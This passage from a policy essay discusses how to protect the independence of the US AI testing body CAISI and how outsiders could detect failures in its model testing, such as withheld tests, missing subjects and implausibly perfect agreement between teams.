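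CAISI has lost two directors within months, and a fixed term of five or six years would give the next one more security. But a fixed term alone would not be enough. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who had a four-year term, hours after a weak jobs report. A law could allow dismissal only for misconduct, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

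Congress could require the president to explain in advance any dismissal of the facility's director, as it does for inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal departments. But Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without giving the required notice. The best protection for the facility's work may therefore be a deputy and staff who can keep testing and reporting after the director has gone.

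### How failure would show

Outsiders could track how many tests the body starts, finishes and withholds, even though they cannot judge a secret test itself. If the body finished 12 tests in a quarter and withheld two, encryption might be the reason, but if it withheld ten, including every test of an American model, Congress should ask who decided to withhold them.

Missing subjects are another warning sign. A reader who compares CAISI's reports can already see that the tests for Chinese propaganda have disappeared. A standard list of contents would make such gaps obvious, because the testing body would have to print "not tested" or "withheld" under the heading of any subject it left out.

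Perfect agreement between the two teams should also cause concern. If each team overlooks a dangerous ability one time in five, as in the example, independent teams would disagree about 32% of the models that have it. They would agree on ten such models in a row only about 2% of the time. A longer run of agreement could mean that both teams had become very good, that they were sharing tasks, or that one was copying the other. A reviewer with clearance could find out which by reading the original records.

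An attack carried out with a model that the tests had cleared would be the worst sign, but one case would prove little because even good tests miss some dangers. Investigators would need to know whether the testers had missed the danger or had reported it to officials who ignored them. They could find out only if the testing body had kept a dated copy of its original findings where those officials could not change it.
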